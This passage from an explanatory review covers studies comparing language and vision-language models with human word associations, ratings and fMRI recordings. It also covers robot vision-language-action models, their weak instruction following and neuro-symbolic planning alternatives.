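| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% |

The models gave far more word associations than people did, and less than half as many answers about feelings. Their share of answers about the senses and movement was closer to that of people.

A model's totals can be similar to people's even if it mentions feelings for the wrong nouns, so Chlapanis and colleagues compared the answers word by word. Suppose ten people give 40 answers for "panic" and 24 are feelings, a share of 0.6, while a model's share is 0.2. The researchers correlated people's shares with the model's across all 293 nouns, did the same for the other three categories, and averaged the four correlations.

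The best model reached about 0.38, while the human ceiling, the agreement expected between two groups of people, was about 0.97. In the other experiment, which used 235 abstract words and a different set of categories, the best model reached 0.37 and the ceiling was 0.92. Larger models did no better. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.37, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.26. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

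Chlapanis and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap:

- Asking for 8 or 12 answers instead of 4 raised the best score among the three leading models only to 0.35.
- Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of gave at most 0.34, and asking the model to recall personal experiences lowered the scores of all three.
- Combining the answers of all 21 models, to imitate a varied group of people, gave 0.39.
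- Two models that had not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot scored 0.41 and 0.45, higher than their chatbot versions. These needed extra examples in the prompt, which can influence the answers.

The last result suggests that chatbot training causes some of the gap. The models without it still gave word associations in over 40% of their answers, as one might expect of systems trained to predict the next word. The researchers could not separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

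#### Knowing a quality without mentioning it

The same 21 models did much better at giving ratings than free answers. In a third experiment, they rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. On the 93 words that the two tasks shared, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling for ratings and 32% for free answers.

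So the models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when the question doesn't call for it. The gap is therefore weaker evidence about what the models have learned than a correlation of 0.38 suggests. A chatbot asked for properties of "justice" may give something close to a definition because that is usually a helpful answer. Still, the free answers show what the model connects with a word by default, which ratings can't.

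To see whether the information is also present inside a model, Chlapanis and colleagues examined the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Single features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

The researchers looked for features that became active just before the model would produce a noun of a given kind, such as one for an emotion, then checked whether these features correlated with people's ratings of the 751 nouns. For most scales, the best feature had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 with the human ratings, sometimes higher than the correlation between the model's own ratings and the human ones. Correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time. With so many words, correlations as high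 as 0.6 to 0.8 are unlikely to arise by chance, even when researchers pick the best of many features.

The researchers also held some of these features at a high value while the smaller model listed properties. Raising the social feature increased the share of social answers by 14.7%, and raising the internal-state feature increased the share of answers about internal states by 9.4%. The features therefore influence what the model writes. But they also respond to words outside their category, and both models come from one family, so the researchers treat this part as exploratory. The features also don't show where the information came from, since a feature that follows ratings of emotion could come entirely from training on text about emotions.

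#### Image training and free descriptions

Chlapanis and colleagues looked for an effect of images by comparing Qwen3 with Qwen3-VL, its vision-language counterpart, at two sizes:

| | Free answers, change with images | Ratings, text-only | Ratings, vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | −0.019 | 0.507 | 0.457 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.100 | 0.703 | 0.517 |

The vision-language models were further from people on every comparison. This conflicts with what Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4 and Gemini. The Qwen models are more closely matched, because they come from one family and have the same size, but the two versions may differ in their other training, and there are only two pairs. The choice of words also matters, since the free answers concerned abstract nouns, for which pictures help least, as Pezzelle and colleagues found with similarity ratings. But the text-only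 models also did better on the ratings, which covered 751 nouns and included scales such as colour and visual form.

### How researchers compare a model with a brain

Comparing models with brain recordings avoids some problems of asking them questions, because the result doesn't depend on how a model interprets an instruction. Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often 2 millimetres wide. A person's response to the word "bird" is then a list of numbers, one per voxel, much like a model's vector for the word.

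The two lists have different lengths, and their entries don't correspond. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing only the distances between words.

The other approach, called encoding, learns to predict the brain's response from the model's vector. Let each row of X be the model's vector for one stimulus, and let y hold one voxel's responses. The researcher finds the weights w that minimise

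‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

The first term measures the prediction errors. The second keeps the weights small so that the formula doesn't just fit the noise, and α sets the strength of this term. The researcher fits w on most of the stimuli and checks how well it predicts the responses to the rest. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies and found that 22 used encoding.

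Encoding usually gives higher scores because its fitting step can pick out whatever is useful in the model's vector, but this can also hide differences between models. Similarity analysis has no fitting step, so it is better suited to testing whether images made a model more like the brain, though its correlations are often very low.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two studies with overlapping teams at the University of Amsterdam used similarity analysis to answer this question and came to opposite conclusions.

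*Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment* (Bavaresco and Fernández, 2025) reports that text-only models matched fMRI recordings more closely than models also trained on images or sounds. The recordings came from 36 people who saw 320 nouns one at a time, half naming objects and half events, and judged how often they encountered each thing. The main comparison used three models built from BERT by contrastive learning. SimCSE was trained on text alone, MCSE on the same text plus 83,000 captioned photographs, and CLAP on 633,526 pairs of sounds and captions. The researchers also tested BERT and VisualBERT.

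BERT had a correlation of 0.23 with the brain responses, compared with 0.27 for human ratings on 48 aspects of experience, such as colour, hand action and unpleasantness. SimCSE did better than MCSE, and BERT did better than VisualBERT. CLAP's correlation was zero, so learning from sounds did not help in this case.

Bavaresco and Fernández then asked whether the image-trained models contained anything extra. They fitted a line that predicts the distances in the image-trained model, y, from those in its text-only counterpart, x, and kept only what the line could not explain:

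r_i = y_i − (a + b x_i)

If images had added information that the brain also uses, these leftovers r would still correlate with the brain's distances. The correlation was 0.00 for both MCSE and VisualBERT.

Most researchers would expect the opposite result, so Bavaresco and Fernández checked theirs in several ways. They had given the models each noun in stock sentences such as "Someone mentioned the …". When they switched to caption-like sentences, every model improved but the ranking stayed the same. They also analysed objects and events separately. BERT and VisualBERT did not differ significantly on objects, so most of VisualBERT's disadvantage came from event words, such as names of social occasions and sounds. Even the text half of CLIP, which had trained on far more pictures, did not beat BERT.

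*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024; published in 2026) found that models trained on images had an advantage in matching brain recordings. The recordings came from 16 people who thought about 180 concepts. Each concept word appeared in six different sentences and, in a separate condition, with six different pictures. The models received the same sentences or pictures as the people.

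For sentences, VisualBERT had a correlation of 0.10 with activity in the brain's language network, and LXMERT, another early vision-language model, had 0.08. Both correlations were significantly higher than BERT's. The newer models LLaVA-NeXT and IDEFICS2, which generate text about images, matched brain activity no better than Llama 3 and Mistral, the language models inside them.

With pictures, every vision-language model beat its text-only counterpart, and VisualBERT reached 0.48 in the visual network. That comparison is uneven, since people and vision-language models had the picture and text-only models had just the word. The researchers therefore repeated it without pictures:

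| Vision-language model, given only the word | Loss without the picture | Compared with its text-only counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | large | better than BERT |
| LXMERT | small | better than BERT |
| IDEFICS2 | small | better than Mistral |
| LLaVA-NeXT | large | worse than Llama 3 in the visual network |
| ALIGN | large | worse than BERT |

Three of the five vision-language models in the table still had an advantage without the picture. This is the study's best evidence that image training changed how a model represents words, though it holds only for some designs. LXMERT also has no matched counterpart, because it trained from scratch instead of starting from BERT.

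#### Why the results differ

The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested BERT and VisualBERT and put them in opposite orders. Almost everything else changed:

| | Bavaresco and Fernández | Bavaresco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the scanner | 36 | 16 |
| Words | 320 nouns | 180 nouns, verbs, adjectives and others |
| What people saw | one word at a time | the word in sentences or with pictures |
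| Brain areas | a network involved in word meaning | the language network and the visual network |
| What models received | the word in stock sentences | the same material as the people |
| Layers compared | average of the best three | the best one |

Bavaresco and colleagues favour an explanation based on context. Someone who reads that the bird flew around the cage is more likely to picture a bird than someone who reads "bird" alone while judging how often they see birds. If picturing things makes brain responses resemble those of a model trained on images, isolated words would hide the resemblance.

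This is plausible, but neither study tests it. Bavaresco and Fernández gave the models caption-like sentences but did not change what the people had read. The difference could also come from the brain areas, since the study of isolated nouns did not target the visual network, or from the words, since half of that study's nouns named events, where images helped least. Scanning the same people as they read the same words alone and in sentences, then comparing the same brain areas, would show whether context is responsible.

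The small gaps between models are another reason for caution. With sentences, VisualBERT's correlation differed from those of the other models by a few hundredths. Such gaps can be statistically significant because 180 concepts make 16,110 pairs, and the test apparently treats each pair as a separate observation. But the pairs overlap, since "bird" alone appears in 179 of them. A different set of 180 words might well change the order of models this close together.

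Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Brain Encoding Models for Multi-Modal Stimuli*, studied six people watching feature films with sound. Models trained on both video and sound predicted activity in several language areas better than video-only models did. The study didn't include a text-only language model, so it can't show whether video and sound add anything to what text provides.

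### Brain areas that respond to a concept in any format

The language network processes words and sentences, but this is different from representing what they are about. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for brain areas that respond to a concept however it is presented. They used the same recordings of 180 concepts, including those from a third format, which showed each word in a cloud of related words.

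For each voxel, they listed its average response to every concept in sentences (S), with pictures (P) and in word clouds (W), and correlated the lists:

C = ⅓ [ r(S, P) + r(S, W) + r(W, P) ]

A voxel has a high C if, for example, it responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats. Voxels with a reliably high C clustered in three areas of the left hemisphere: one in the temporal lobe that overlaps with the language network, one in the lower frontal lobe, and one on the underside of the brain, in an area involved in vision.

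Ryskina and colleagues then tested 15 models, 11 of them text-only. Across 360 brain areas, the models predicted activity better where responses were more consistent across formats. The correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. It was only 0.17 for pictures, because the models also predicted activity in visual areas that respond to images without representing concepts consistently.

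In the visual area on the underside of the brain, how well models predicted a voxel rose with the voxel's consistency but was unrelated to how strongly it responded to language. Text-only models predicted activity in this area too, so what they learn from text overlaps with something the brain uses for both pictures and words. This is hard to explain if they had learned only about words.

The study also compares two closely matched pairs of models, LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna and Qwen2.5-VL with Qwen2.5. Given only text, the vision-language models matched the brain recordings about as well as the text-only models did. Adding the pictures to their input improved the match, most of all in the visual area. Image training therefore let these models use pictures without noticeably changing how they represented words, which agrees with several of the matched-pair tests on text.

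### What a resemblance can't tell us

A model's resemblance to people doesn't show that grounding produced it. Text-only models show most of the resemblance found in these studies, and the resemblance can also increase without any new experience of the world. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning language models on part of the Lancaster norms made their sensorimotor ratings substantially better. The models learned what ratings people give for smell, for example, without smelling anything.

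*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes comparing grounded models with ungrounded ones. If their representations don't differ measurably, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters for the question at hand. If they do differ, human data can eventually show which is the better model of the mind. But this works only if the models differ only in grounding. The brain studies lacked the captions-only control that Yun and colleagues had used, so any difference, in either direction, could come from the captions. Bavaresco and Fernández suspect that caption language makes word meanings more concrete.

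Some of the match between models and brains may not come from learning. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size. The apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once the study controlled for the length of the models' vectors, because longer vectors give a fitted formula more numbers to use.

A closer resemblance to people also does not mean that a system works better. LLaVA-NeXT and IDEFICS2 are far more capable than VisualBERT and LXMERT, but matched brain recordings less well in most of Bavaresco and colleagues' comparisons. SimCSE and MCSE beat BERT on tests of sentence similarity but also matched brain recordings less well. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked for free descriptions, an open model with 8 billion parameters came closer to people than GPT-5.4 did. López-Cardona and colleagues report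 that, in another study, models trained on about 100 million words matched brain responses almost as well as models trained on billions, which predict text much better.

Training a model to resemble people more closely would test more directly whether resemblance is useful. The evidence so far is mixed. Ryskina and colleagues cite 2019 work in which changes that made a model more brain-like also improved its performance. But in a study of moral reasoning that López-Cardona and colleagues review, fine-tuning language models on brain recordings did not consistently improve either their match with the brain or their answers.

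## Words that guide robots

Robots are an attractive test of whether a system has connected words to things, because a robot told to put the red cup to the left of the plate either does it or doesn't. But not every failure is a failure to connect words to things. The robot may go for the blue cup because the word "red" had no effect, take the steps in an order that can't work, or choose the right cup and steps and then drop the cup. A success rate combines these failures, and it can be high even when the instruction had no effect on the robot's actions. Researchers can separate the causes by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same, giving the robot a correct plan, or testing a single movement on its own.

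### Missed grasps

In a 2025 comparison of four robot models, Zhang and colleagues attributed most failures to movement. They reviewed 180 failed attempts and classified each by its earliest error. Bad grasps accounted for 32%, badly timed or misplaced releases for 18%, and gradual drift off course for 15%. Carrying out the wrong instruction accounted for only 10%, and misinterpreting a phrase for 6%. In a simulated scene with three coloured cubes, π0 picked up the cube of the named colour 55% to 80% of the time without training on that task, but it never managed to stack one cube on another. The researchers conclude that large models have "strong semantic grounding but poor contact precision".

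Their own results support only part of this. π0 picked up the blue cube about 75% of the time when told only to do that, but only about 35% of the time when told to put it on the red cube. Both commands begin with the same movement, so the longer instruction must have caused the drop.

The tests on a real robot hardly depended on words. ACT, the model that takes no instructions, cleaned a dish in 86% of trials and put a sponge in a pot in 85%. π0 scored 87% and 83%.

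Fine movement remains hard. In *Beyond Actions*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that their model had a 51% success rate on DexJoCo, a test for robot hands with fingers. π0.5, the successor to π0, scored about 39%.

### Changing only the words

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept each scene the same and changed only the object named in the instruction. They did this in six scenes with real robots and in tasks from LIBERO, a simulated test in which a robot arm handles household objects. The newly named object was always visible and within reach.

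| | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| four models in simulation | 0.5–13.0% | 86.5–98.3% |
| π0.5 on a real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 on a real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

In simulation, the models still completed the old task in 69.5% to 95.0% of trials, so clumsiness can't explain the failure. Jiang and colleagues point out that robot datasets often pair a scene with a single target, so a model can learn what to do from the scene alone, just as a robot can ignore "red" when the table holds only one cup.

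The instruction did matter in other tests. When the researchers replaced it with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success on the original tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the same part of LIBERO, and from 98.0% to 11.7% in LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share one scene. The models therefore depend on words most when the scene alone doesn't reveal the task. Probes could also identify the newly named object from the models' internal states, but this information rarely guided the arm.

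Other experiments had similar results. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six models an empty instruction. All six started moving in every trial, and five often completed a task that nobody had requested. In two versions of GR00T, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out, but the robot moved even when the request was impossible.

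In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined instructions about how to do a task, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". They collected failed attempts in simulation and had a vision-language model write a short correction for each. Then they reran each attempt from the same starting position in three ways: with a new random seed and no correction, with the correction, and with the correction's advice reversed.

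| Share of failures that succeeded on the rerun | Plain retry | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| three general models, 390 failures | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| two models designed to follow instructions better, 294 failures | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The plain retry had an advantage because only it used a new seed. The comparison between the last two columns is fairer. Good and bad advice both helped little, and the difference between them was not statistically significant for any of the five models.

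Park and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the training data, where one instruction covers a whole recording. They kept the recorded movements but added descriptions of each part. After retraining, the models moved in the direction that a correction specified in about 84% of trials, up from about 53%, where chance is 50%. So a lack of suitable words in the data was at least part of the problem. But success rates did not consistently rise, and none of the models was reliable on a new test where the instruction alone specified, for example, the path around a transparent barrier.

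### Compiling an instruction into steps

Neuro-symbolic systems can give an instruction a more definite role by turning it into a plan. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NS-VLA*, did this for VLA-Adapter, a small vision-language-action model. A hand-written grammar splits the instruction into steps of seven kinds: pick, place, open, close, turn on, turn off and push. "Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" becomes:

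1. Pick up the black bowl.
2. Place the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet.
3. Close the bottom drawer of the cabinet.

The model receives the original instruction with the current step added. It advances to the next step only when a small trained classifier labels the current one complete and the gripper passes a fixed check. After "pick", the last command to the gripper must have been to close, and its fingers must still be some distance apart, because fingers that closed on nothing would meet. After "place", the gripper must have held something during the step and then opened. With this check, 68.2% of advances came no more than three short bursts of movement before the simulator registered the step as complete, compared with 23.2% without it.

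The put-left-of concept described earlier has the precondition holding(x), where x is a particular object. Here the check shows only that the gripper is holding *something*. The plan therefore orders the steps, but the neural network still has to identify the black bowl.

Every system in the comparison learned from five demonstrations per task, a tenth of the number available:

| | VLA-Adapter | NS-VLA |
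|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all tasks | 71.2% | 76.5% |
| LIBERO-Long, tasks with several steps | 29.3% | 42.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus, with changes to lighting, wording, camera and so on | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| real robot, 100 trials per system | 40.0% | 60.0% |

NS-VLA's gain over VLA-Adapter on long tasks is uncertain because VLA-Adapter's results varied widely. Over three training runs, VLA-Adapter averaged 29.5% with a standard deviation of 25.6 points, while NS-VLA averaged 45.3% with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

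Most of the benefit also seems to come from training, not from following a plan during the task. Removing the plan at test time only lowered success on long tasks from 40.6% to 38.0%. Removing a practice stage, in which the model tries the tasks and learns from its successes, lowered it to 28.2%. Without the plan, VLA-Adapter could not benefit from this practice because it failed all 640 attempts.

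On the real robot, each system attempted ten tasks ten times. With 100 trials per system, the margin of error on the 20-point gain is about 14 points either way. NS-VLA also gained 20 points on tasks that only required picking something up. These tasks have one-step plans, and NS-VLA receives the same input for them as VLA-Adapter. That part of the gain must come from differences in training or from chance.

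The grammar is also limited because its seven steps do not include "wipe", "fold" or "unzip". An instruction that uses one of these verbs would need new rules or would run as a single undivided step.

Models without a symbolic plan do far better on the same tests with more training. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a version of OpenVLA-OFT, raising the model's success rate from 17.3% to 97.6% on LIBERO-Long and its LIBERO average from 48.9% to 99.0%. Ma, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* that five versions of an end-to-end model scored 96.7% to 98.6% on LIBERO and 71.8% to 76.2% on LIBERO-Plus. On LIBERO-Plus tasks with reworded instructions, the five scored 88.5% to 91.6%, while NS-VLA scored 56.2%.

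These scores aren't a fair comparison with NS-VLA, which had very little data by design, but they show that a robot can complete LIBERO's long tasks without a written plan. They are weaker evidence that the robot understands its instructions. π0.5 scored 98.2% on one set of LIBERO tasks, but when Jiang and colleagues changed the instructions for those tasks, it usually went for the wrong object.

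### Giving the robot a correct plan

Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, compared three systems on a simulated Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of blocks one at a time and may never put a larger block on a smaller one. One version of π0 received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". Another received the correct steps one by one, in words. The third, a neuro-symbolic system, learned the rules for valid moves from demonstrations, used a conventional planner to find the sequence of moves, and carried out each move with a small neural network.

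| | π0, one command | π0, correct steps | Neuro-symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| four blocks, not in training | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| energy per three-block game | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

The single-move test separates movement errors from planning errors. Three blocks take at least seven moves. If each move succeeds independently 87% of the time, a whole game should succeed 0.87⁷ = 38% of the time, close to the 34% that π0 achieved. For the version with correct steps, the same calculation gives 3%, and it won no games. Errors in single moves therefore account for nearly all the failures with three blocks. This agrees with the researchers' view that poor execution was the main cause.

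With four blocks, the same calculation for 15 moves gives π0 with one command a 12% chance of success, but it never succeeded. Both versions of π0 made a different kind of mistake here. They began with the opening move of the three-block game, carrying the top block towards the right-hand platform instead of the middle one. For the version with a single command, this was a failure of planning. The other version was told the correct step in words and still made the familiar movement, much like the models that went for the old target when Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction.

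The neuro-symbolic system received no sentences, so its success is weak evidence about language. Its training data included labels showing which changes between block arrangements are possible. The puzzle also suits a planner because its rules are few and exact. The energy figures leave out π0's original training, which would widen the gap, and the human work of labelling, which would narrow it.

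*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) tested planning in simulators that require no control of a robot arm. A vision-language model collected the relevant facts about a simulated household and wrote them as a formal planning problem, which a planner solved. Success rates were 94.5% to 99.5% in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. The results show that a planner can work from facts supplied by a vision-language model, but the tests did not measure whether a robot could carry out the plan.

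*Bounding Boxes as Goals* (Andreyev, Eum and colleagues, 2026) describes GRASP, a system tested on a real robot arm without any additional training. GPT-5.2 turns a request into a list of objects and the regions where they belong, so "top shelf" becomes a range of heights in the camera image. A vision model finds each object and draws a box around it. A simple controller then turns the arm until the box is centered in the view from the claw's camera, and the claw closes once the box fills enough of the image.

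GRASP succeeded in 66 of 90 trials (73%), with ten trials for each of nine objects. The rate was 87% for easy objects, 77% for medium ones and 57% for hard ones, and the researchers attribute most failures to missed detections and limited cameras. But success meant only finding, grasping and lifting an object. The researchers did not test placing or sorting on the robot, so the trials did not show whether the system could interpret a destination such as "top shelf". They compared GRASP only with reduced versions of itself. The full system succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the reduced versions in 3 to 5, a difference that could be partly due to chance.

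### Learning "left of" by playing

In all these systems, the concepts came from people or from pretrained models. The agent in *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) learned relational concepts by acting, in three Atari video games rather than on a robot. It follows rules such as "if the player is left of a ladder, go right". Like the relation classifiers for puzzle pieces, a small network scores "left of" from the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects.

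A game's score gives little guidance about this, because an agent could learn "left" and "right" the wrong way round. The researchers therefore asked a language model to write a rough version of each concept as code, and added a penalty for departing from it:

L = L_play + (1 − γt/T) · c · L_sketch

L_play is the loss from playing the game, and L_sketch measures how far the learned concept is from the language model's sketch. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, t is the current training step out of T, and γ controls how quickly the penalty fades. These are the average scores in simplified games without enemies:

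| Where the concepts came from | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| none, an ordinary neural network | 1,045 | 453 |
| the language model's sketches, unchanged | 910–1,112 | 559–783 |
| play alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| play guided by the sketches (GRAIL) | 3,540–3,625 | 874–981 |
| hand-written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |

In Kangaroo, the agent needed both the sketch and experience from play. A ladder is useful only if it is on the player's own platform, and the learned concept came to include this condition, which the sketches had missed. In Seaquest, experience alone worked about as well as both together. In Skiing, "left of the flag" came to mean left and slightly uphill of it, because a skier has to steer before reaching the flag. People also adjust spatial words to the situation, as with the umbrella and "over", but GRAIL learned a separate "left" for each game, and none of them would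 work in general.

Shindo and colleagues supplied the list of concepts, a language model wrote the rules, and the program read the objects' positions from the game's memory, so the agent never had to find a ladder in a picture or interpret a sentence.

In the full games, a higher score did not always mean better play. GRAIL scored highest in Kangaroo but reached the goal only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the agent with hand-written concepts. In Seaquest, the agent with hand-written concepts scored highest but never rescued all the divers, while GRAIL did so about once per game.

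Some learned concepts were wrong, typically when the penalty was too weak. "Left of the ladder" sometimes applied to a ladder on a different platform. "On the ladder" favoured the top platform even for ladders lower down, probably because the largest reward was at the top.
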